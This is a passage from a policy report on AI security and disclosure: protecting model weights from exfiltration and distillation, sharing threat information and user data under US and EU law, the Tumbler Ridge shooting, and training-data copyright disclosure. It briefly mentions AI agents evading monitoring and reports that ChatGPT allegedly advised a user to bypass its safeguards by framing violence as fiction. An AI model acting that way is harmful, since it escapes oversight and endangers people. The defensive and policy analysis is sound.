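Model weights are harder to steal because the file is so large. If a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

- At 1 gigabit per second, copying takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

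If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to the lower speed, its security staff have nine days to notice an unusual flow of data and cut the connection. At the higher speed, an intruder could finish copying the weights in one night.

A limit on outgoing bandwidth leaves room for legitimate work because text is compact. A 10-megabit link can carry about 400 pages a second, at 3,000 bytes a page. That is ample for a team of evaluators, though a public service with millions of users would need far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them an incredibly useful tool that need not significantly restrict normal use and others saying they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both groups could be right about different systems. Limits on outgoing bandwidth are among the ten weight-security controls in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

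If nobody notices an intruder, a limit only delays the theft. Over a year, the slow link could carry 39 copies of the file, and RAND says that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Limits therefore need to be combined with monitoring. Compressing the file to half its size would also halve the delay. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers three responses: making the weights harder to compress, changing them regularly so that pieces taken at different times do not fit together, and adding a hidden watermark. A watermark could help investigators identify a stolen copy but would not recover it.

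An intruder might also disguise the weights as ordinary answers from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the model would really have produced the answers being sent out. This is meant to slow covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years, which would help a developer move from level 3 to level 4. Neither this check nor a network limit stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building or stealing a second copy stored elsewhere.

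Limits on outgoing data do even less against distillation, in which someone trains a different model on the original's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six AI companies in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The technique can also capture how a model reasons (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Anthropic defines a successful attack as one that collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts. If each is 100 kilobytes, they total one gigabyte, which passes through the 10-megabit link in about 13 minutes.

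Developers have to defend against distillation by controlling who can query the model and how much its answers reveal. Anthropic shows users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Other models that it trained on transcripts with these defences gained clearly less in coding and cyber skills, but the results in biology were mixed. The company called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to bypass them. Evaluators may need the full reasoning to judge a model, so their accounts need closer protection than customers' accounts.

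### Descriptions of a developer's defences

A complete description of a developer's defences would save an attacker months of investigation by revealing which controls have gaps and which staff can approve access. RAND's level 4 therefore calls for companies to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* is a useful example of partial disclosure. It names the company's ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, but redacts the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders can see what kind of system Anthropic has and that parts of it are incomplete, but not which parts. According to the report, Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in the monitoring of its own AI agents to keep this information out of search indexes and AI training data. A future model could otherwise learn from it how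 to avoid the monitoring.

If a government collects such documents from every developer, an attacker could use a single break-in to compare several companies and go after the one with the weakest defences. This adds to the danger that the Congressional Research Service warned of. Storing copies of models in the same place would make the collection an even more valuable target. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The European AI Office's requests to developers in August 2026, which included questions about security, could have produced such a collection of documents.

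Officials can reduce the danger by reading the details on site and recording only the company's security level, how many serious weaknesses remain and when the company must fix them. If an agency needs full documents, it could store each company's files separately and delete them on a fixed date. This would slow comparisons between companies, but a regulator rarely needs to compare network diagrams.

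### Help from security agencies

Security agencies have knowledge that companies cannot buy, because they study foreign intelligence services and run highly secure facilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that US agencies share intelligence about threats and their own security practices with AI companies. The agencies may have to withhold intelligence that would expose a source, but they can still explain how to run a secure building or vet staff. CSET also recommends that the NSA and CAISI explore how companies could reach the highest security levels, and that defence research agencies fund secure interfaces that any developer could use.

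Some of this cooperation has already happened. NIST reports that CAISI and UK AISI helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their AI systems, and that both companies then published accounts of the improvements they made. This is good evidence that government testers can help with particular flaws, but it doesn't show that they can protect weights from a hostile state. RAND expects that reaching level 5 will probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get there, partly because AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

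Money and competition are obstacles too. ProtoThema notes that stricter access controls could slow a company down while its rivals carry on. A legal requirement that applied to all of them would reduce this disadvantage. OpenAI has asked governments to require developers, and the companies that run or deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. An American law would still leave foreign competitors free to spend less on security.

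To get useful help from an agency, a developer has to reveal where its defences are weak, which carries the same risk of a leak as any other report. Part of the NSA's work is breaking into foreign networks, so a company with customers abroad may also worry about how the agency will use what it learns. Both concerns are easier to manage if the agency's specialists work at the developer's site, under written limits on what they may take away.

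## Sharing threat information and user data

When a developer investigates misuse of its model, it often learns something that could protect people outside the company, such as a new way past safeguards or an unknown flaw in a hospital's software. Threat information means facts about attackers, misuse, vulnerabilities and ways of breaking safeguards that one organisation shares so that others can defend themselves. Developers find much of it in users' conversations. They can usually describe a technique without revealing who used it, but a warning that someone may be planning a killing is little use without a name.

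### Channels between developers

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to warn one another about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data;
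- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is responsible and how they do it;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine such purposes, including improving safeguards, tests and monitoring. Without this limit, a company would hesitate to send a rival details of what its newest model can do.

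Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either research or an attack. These claims are plausible, but the Forum does not report the number of warnings or the response times, and it gives no example of a warning that stopped an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found it unclear how companies were using the agreement.

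The agreement also leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, which do not belong to the Forum. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies. In May, it was still exploring what to share with governments, so an agency cannot assume that it will receive the warnings members send each other.

Distillation suits these exchanges because it takes large numbers of queries, often from many accounts, and each developer sees only the queries to its own models. Developers could compare network addresses, payment patterns and the timing and wording of queries to recognise when accounts that look unrelated belong to one operation. The Forum's category of threats seems wide enough to cover this, although neither its announcement nor its progress report mentions distillation. An exchange limited to members would miss queries to some targeted models, because US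 agencies named xAI's Grok among the targets in September 2026 and xAI is not a member.

### The clearinghouse and government briefings

The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Pentagon run Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to identify the companies involved. AI models can now find software flaws so quickly that several teams may report the same flaw or waste time on one that does not exist.

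ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes how Gold Eagle takes in a report, checks whether the flaw is real and removes duplicates. A report that qualifies opens a case on VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. Validated findings then go to the software's makers and to organisations that run it, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. In Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

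A developer can report a flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse without sending any user data. The clearinghouse has no obvious way to handle reports of suspicious customers or of requests about pathogens, so it cannot replace a direct contact at a security agency.

Governments also brief developers. US law calls for procedures to share classified warnings with company staff who have security clearances, and declassified versions with others. CSET suggests several channels for AI companies, including an information-sharing centre for the industry and CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which has already run AI exercises. The Forum could also act as a single point of contact. An agency might usefully describe how a foreign group registers its accounts, so that a developer can search its logs for the pattern. If the agency then asks who owns the matching accounts, it is requesting user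 data, and different laws apply.

### US law on stored conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications providers may reveal about their customers. It forbids providers that serve the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages to anyone unless an exception applies. A provider also needs an exception to give a government agency account records, such as a customer's name and login times, but it may give those records to "any person other than a governmental entity". The Act therefore restricts a developer more when it shares account records with the police than when it shares them with a rival.

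Congress did not write the Act with chatbots in mind, but lawyers generally expect it to cover them. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel that thought many chatbots probably qualify. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably prevents civil litigants from subpoenaing OpenAI for a customer's chats. Stanford CIS (2026), a law centre at Stanford University, examined an affidavit in which a federal agent cited the Act when seeking ChatGPT records. An agent's affidavit does not settle the law, but a developer would be unwise to assume that it is free to disclose prompts.

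The emergency exception matters most for threats of violence. A provider may, but does not have to, disclose messages to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone is at risk of being killed or seriously injured and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. The exception covers only communications related to the emergency, so a threat in one conversation does not justify sending the police years of chats. The Act defines a governmental entity as an American one, so it is unclear whether the exception lets a provider send messages directly to foreign police.

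Police normally need a warrant to get the contents of chats, except in emergencies. They can also get chats without going through the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which officers found incriminating ChatGPT conversations on a suspect's phone after he reportedly agreed to a search.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

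Companies have broader legal authority to share technical warnings. The 2015 Act lets them share a "cyber threat indicator" with one another or the government for cybersecurity purposes, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. The "notwithstanding" phrase appears to override the ban on disclosing stored messages when a message is an indicator. The Act also protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits and antitrust claims.

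An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things like a security flaw, hostile scanning of a network or a method of defeating a security control. Before sharing one, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It can do so by review or with software. For example, it may share the attacker's email address but must remove a patient's name from the same log.

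The Act's real-time system automatically passes indicators, along with any personal data left in them, to seven federal departments and offices, including the Justice and Defense Departments. The U.S. Code lets agencies use indicators to fix computers, respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, and prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and espionage. Investigators may therefore also read a report that a developer sends in to get a flaw fixed.

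The Act covers attacks on information systems, so it leaves out some threats that worry AI developers, such as conversations about producing a virus that infects people. It may not cover jailbreaks either, because a user can get forbidden text out of a model without harming the security of the computers that run it. The Act's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Someone who distills a model through ordinary consumer accounts could argue that this exclusion applies, though the argument is weaker if they used stolen credentials or a business contract.

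Companies also cannot be sure how long the Act will last. Congress has let it lapse twice, first on 30 September 2025. The February 2026 extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. Another extension, in a stopgap funding bill, carried the Act to 11 December 2026, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that expiry date as of 23 November. The House's defence bill would renew the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version of the bill.

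Industry groups say that Gold Eagle would be at risk without the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). These groups want a long renewal, so they have reason to stress the danger. If the Act lapses, a developer can still report a software flaw as long as the report contains no user data. It would need another legal basis to include an attacker's messages, and its lawyers might well tell it to wait.

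### European users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a developer that offers its services to people in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Network addresses and account numbers usually count as personal data under the GDPR, even when no name is attached to them.

The developer needs one of the lawful bases in Article 6 for each disclosure. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American reporting requirement isn't enough. Protecting someone's life is another basis. For routine security warnings, the most likely basis is the developer's legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the user's rights. The regulation's recitals accept network security as such an interest, along with reporting possible crimes to a competent authority in individual cases. That wording supports a report about one dangerous user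 much better than a continuous feed of suspicious accounts.

Under the principle of data minimisation, the developer may send only what the purpose requires. If another company can block an attack using a list of network addresses, it does not need users' conversations.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a court or agency outside the EU cannot rely on its own order alone to obtain Europeans' data. The order must be based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, unless the GDPR's other transfer rules allow the disclosure. One of those rules allows transfers that protect someone's life, but only when the person whose data is shared is unable to consent, which does not cover a suspect who would simply refuse. In an emergency, the developer would usually do better to call the police where the user lives, who can also reach the user sooner.

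### Which fields to send

A hypothetical American user finds a new jailbreak and uses it to get a model to write code that exploits an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use for remote access. He then writes that he will attack a named hospital on Friday night and that patients will die. A reviewer at the developer reads the conversation and finds the threat credible. The entries below are judgements about what each recipient needs under the laws described above.

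| Field | Another developer | Cyber agency | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | General pattern, without the user's wording | A sentence of explanation | Nothing |
| The flaw and the attack code | Warning signs to look for | Full technical detail | A short explanation |
| Network addresses used for the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hospital's name | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user's name, email address and payment details | No | Only those that identify the source of the attack | Yes |
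| The threatening messages | No | The planned date | Exact words and enough context to judge them |
| Other conversations | No | No | Only with a warrant |

The developer should call the police and the agency at once, and write to other developers after closing the account. It should rewrite the jailbreak as a template, because a verbatim prompt may count as the contents of a communication. It can also send the hospital the technical warning signs under the 2015 Act, but the emergency exception doesn't let it send the user's messages there, because a private hospital is not a governmental entity.

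If the user had written the same code without threatening anyone, the police column would be almost empty. He might be a security researcher working for the hospital. The agency could still get the flaw fixed without learning who he was.

### False alarms

Automated filters find most of the conversations that reviewers read, and even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when it checks a huge number of people. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and its filter wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000 each week, it would flag about 12,000 innocent people, compared with perhaps 90 people who are planning serious violence. The error rate and the figure of 90 are invented, because developers do not publish their error rates.

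1. The filter flags about 12,000 innocent people a week (1.2 billion divided by 100,000).
2. Together with the 90 real threats, that makes 12,090 flags.
3. The share of flags that are right is 90 divided by 12,090, or about 0.7%.

For half its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one user in 13 million. Human reviewers can correct some of its errors. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, reviewing them all takes about 2,000 hours a week, or about 50 full-time staff. Suppose the reviewers clear 99% of the innocent users and recognise 90% of the real threats. The company would then refer 201 people to the police every week, 120 of them innocent, and miss nine of the 90 threats the filter had found.

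If the reviewers required stronger evidence, they would refer fewer innocent people but miss more dangerous ones. OpenAI had to make this choice about an account in 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter in June 2025, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

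An automated system had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations that described gun violence. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous sources cited by the Wall Street Journal and relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company decided against it because it saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which it described as its threshold in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It defended a high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the killings.

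Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reported that OpenAI found the second account after police released the shooter's name. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company promised to improve its detection of banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting police, and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. It also said that it no longer required a user to name a target, a method and a time before referring them to police, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

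Later reports suggest that the conversations were worse than OpenAI's first statements implied. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) points out that the article did not describe its sources. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed a further allegation that the chatbot had given advice on weapon accessories in the months before the shooting. If these reports are accurate, some of the most serious conversations may have taken place on the second account, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed.

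Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, so a report from OpenAI might have led only to another visit. But officers who knew about those visits could have understood the conversations better than OpenAI's staff, who had only the text and decided not to refer the account.

### The order on ChatGPT logs

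Developers also have to consider that the conversations they store may be sought as evidence in lawsuits. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI wanted the logs as evidence for their copyright claims. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

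In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that the vast majority of them had nothing to do with the case. She held that users had enough protection from the sampling, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs. A district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

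Those safeguards are substantial, but they cannot guarantee anonymity, because people often describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their conversations. The users were not parties to the case, and most of them probably never learned whether their conversations were in the sample. A developer that stores more conversations to look for dangerous people also has more to hand over when somebody sues it.

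### A duty to warn

The emergency exception does not require American developers to disclose anything, even when they believe someone is in danger. Supporters of a duty to warn often cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which a student told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later did so. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

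A developer may likewise be the only party that has read the threat. If it only bans the user, he can open another account or switch to a competitor, and nobody who could intervene learns of the threat. A legal duty would also replace thresholds that each company sets privately and can change at any time. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

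One important weakness of the analogy with therapists is that a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, whereas a reviewer at a developer reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. A company that could be sued for every killer it missed, but not for a mistaken report, would tend to report almost everyone the filter flagged, which in the example above would mean reporting about 12,000 innocent people a week.

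People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think doing so could lead to a police visit, and a calm answer might have steered some of them towards help. The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared a similar effect on therapy. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties on therapists had raised homicides by about 5%. This is only one estimate and may not apply to chatbots, but it means lawmakers cannot assume such a duty saves lives.

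Much of the disagreement is about searching rather than reporting. US law requires providers to report the child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. A government order to scan every conversation would face a constitutional challenge, because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent and need a warrant. However, if companies must report only what they happen to find, they have a reason to look less carefully.

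A narrow duty to report seems better than either silence or compulsory scanning. It could apply once a trained reviewer concludes that a user poses a serious danger to other people, and require a report within a day to police who can act on it. The duty should not depend on a named victim or a date, since OpenAI's old threshold failed partly because it required too much certainty from a conversation. Developers acting in good faith would need protection both when they report someone harmless and when they fail to report someone dangerous, or they would go back to reporting everyone.

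Lawmakers would also need figures to judge whether the duty worked, including how many accounts each company reviewed, how many it referred and how many referrals the police found justified. The attorney general must already tell Congress each year how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department. That count leaves out referrals to local police and foreign forces such as the RCMP.

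## Disclosing training data under copyright law

The publishers that obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations were suing OpenAI for copying their articles to train its models. Developers copy huge numbers of texts, images and recordings for training. Many of these are under copyright, and outsiders usually cannot tell which ones a developer used. The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of their sources but not a list of individual works, and the most detailed lists have come from lawsuits.

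### Who needs the list and why developers withhold it

Copyright owners, such as authors, artists and publishers, need to know whether a developer used their work before they can sue or ask for payment. According to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), they have no reliable way to confirm this. A lawsuit could provide one through discovery, when each side hands over relevant records. In the United States, however, an owner normally has to state a plausible claim before discovery begins, and may need the developer's records to do that.

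Regulators and researchers need information about training data too. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that without it, privacy authorities cannot assess whether developers trained on sensitive personal data. Safety evaluators need to know whether a model saw their test questions during training, because if it did, a high score might reflect memory instead of ability.

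Developers fear that a list of their training data will help their rivals. When xAI sued to block California's disclosure law, it said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A rival with a precise list could buy the same archives and skip some of the experiments that led the developer to choose them.

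Developers also fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. In February 2023, Meta published a paper on its first Llama model that named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books, among the training data. Book authors sued Meta that July and cited the paper. Meta's paper on the next Llama model, also published that July, did not name the training datasets. Meta had probably written most of it before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit may not explain the change, but other developers' lawyers could see that naming a dataset had led to a lawsuit.

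### From sources to liability

American developers usually defend unlicensed copying as fair use, a doctrine under which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, its effect on the market for the originals and other factors. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected this defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material derived from a competitor's summaries of court rulings. He found that Ross had copied 2,243 summaries by comparing the texts one by one, which he could not have done with only a general description of the dataset. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because Ross appealed and its tool was not generative AI.

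In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and so was its scanning of printed books it had bought. But the evidence showed that Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. He then allowed a class action on behalf of authors and publishers whose books were in two of the pirated collections. He left out another collection, Books3, partly because its records made the books harder to identify.

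Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Authors could look up their titles in a searchable list, which is more than any disclosure law has given them. But the list covers the books Anthropic downloaded, which may differ from those it used for training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, although Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. He found that the 13 authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He left open a separate claim that Meta had passed pirated books on to others while downloading them. The authors have since asked for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already ruled differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors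 Say*.

A developer that discloses downloading books from a pirate library supplies evidence against itself, though one that bought its books could use the receipts as a defence. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work that its owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 eligible books, the total could be from $75 million to $15 billion. Because the potential damages are so large and the law is unsettled, developers have a strong reason to describe their sources vaguely.

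### The EU's policy, summary and documentation

The EU's AI Act requires developers to have a policy explaining how they will comply with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners often do this in a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should not copy. Developers that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice promise to respect these reservations, not to bypass paywalls or crawl known piracy sites, and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. They do not have to publish their copyright policy.

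Developers of open-source models must also publish a summary of their training content, because the EU AI Act's exemption for such models does not cover this duty. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists the fields in the summary.

| Field | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A broad band for each type of data; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Exact size and the mix of sources |
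| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning over 3% of all the public data used of that type | Names of smaller ones, which need only a general description |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data | Licensors, works and prices |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are already publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
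| Scraped websites | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90%, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used prompts or data from its other services, and which services | The data themselves |
| Synthetic data | Names of the marketed AI models that generated it, and information about any others | The generated text or images |
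| Other sources | A description, for example of books the developer scanned itself | Individual works |
| Legal safeguards | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Trade secrets about its methods |

The field on scraped websites is probably the most useful one for rights holders. If a developer scraped 10 million domains, it must list a million of them. A newspaper can also search its own server logs for the crawler's name and check whether the crawler ignored its robots.txt file. But a small website may well be among the other 90%. For those sites, the Commission only recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. An author whose book someone else posted without permission would not know which domain to ask about.

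The field on licensed data has a different weakness. The Commission requires little disclosure here because the rights holders are parties to the licences and presumably know what they agreed to, but the party is often a publisher rather than the author. News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) reports that some participants in a Cambridge University study said that deals were hidden behind claims of commercial sensitivity and that writers had found vague or anonymous entries on their royalty statements. An author in that position cannot use the EU summary to find out whether her publisher licensed her book.

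The technical documentation that authorities can request is more detailed than the public summary. It covers where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them, how many data points there are, and how the developer checked for unsuitable sources and bias. Officials can use it to check whether the public summary is accurate. They must protect the trade secrets it contains, so they cannot simply pass it on to copyright holders who ask for it.

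### What developers have published in the EU

The leading developers were slow to publish summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began, and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They graded all five on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and easy to understand.

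Apertus, a Swiss model, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document received a D and an F. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The good results from small teams suggest that the template is manageable, although small open-source projects have fewer secrets to protect. A summary can also earn a high grade without containing much information. Bria AI scored well partly because it used only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

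Disclosure had improved by August 2026, when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but described them as very difficult to find. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has listed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and several Gemini models among those for which the lab could not find summaries. Some of these summaries may exist on pages the lab did not find.

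In its August requests, the AI Office asked about missing summaries. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used any particular work.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to the public in California, with no minimum size or revenue. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering twelve topics. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* lists several of these, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal data, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

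The first training data summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's statute described the data broadly and gave no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok model was trained on one of her drawings. She might learn a dataset's source and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

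xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, and also challenged it under the First and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech and due process. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, because the company had not shown how its own datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection.

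Mondaq's commentary suggests that the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic weaken xAI's case, since both companies complied without apparent difficulty. This argument is only partly convincing. If the summaries reveal almost nothing, they show that xAI could probably comply for now without revealing much, but not that a detailed summary would be harmless.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so California could still enforce the law against xAI. The appeal concerns only xAI's request to block the law temporarily. Even if California wins, courts may still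 have to decide how detailed a high-level summary must be.

### The proposed TRAIN Act

The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let an individual rights holder demand records from a developer. An owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work could get a subpoena for those records from the clerk of a federal court, without filing a lawsuit. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume infringement unless the developer proved otherwise, according to the legislation tracker ETO AGORA.

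This would remove the need to state a plausible claim before seeing any evidence. It could also be expensive for developers, because thousands of owners could each demand a search. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the bill in July 2025, and two representatives introduced a House version in January 2026. As of June, LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB7209* listed the House bill only as introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

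### Britain's unfinished policy

Britain has no law requiring developers to disclose their training data. Companies need a licence to copy protected works there for commercial training, as Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains. During a British trial in 2025, the image agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of the Stable Diffusion model because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A British rights holder may therefore need to know where a developer copied works as well as which works it copied.

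The government originally preferred to let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Only 3% of the 10,112 people and organisations that answered its online consultation survey supported this, while 88% wanted licences in all cases. These figures show how strongly the creative industries object, but they do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part. In March 2026, the government dropped its preference and promised to develop best practice on "input transparency", meaning disclosure of what goes into a model.

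Baroness Keeley, who chairs a House of Lords committee on communications, replied that best practice would not "promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement". On 13 October, the chair of the House of Commons culture committee asked in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was now responsible for the subject and when the government would publish its review of input transparency. By early December, the government had still not formally ruled out an exception for commercial training.

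### One dataset and three readers

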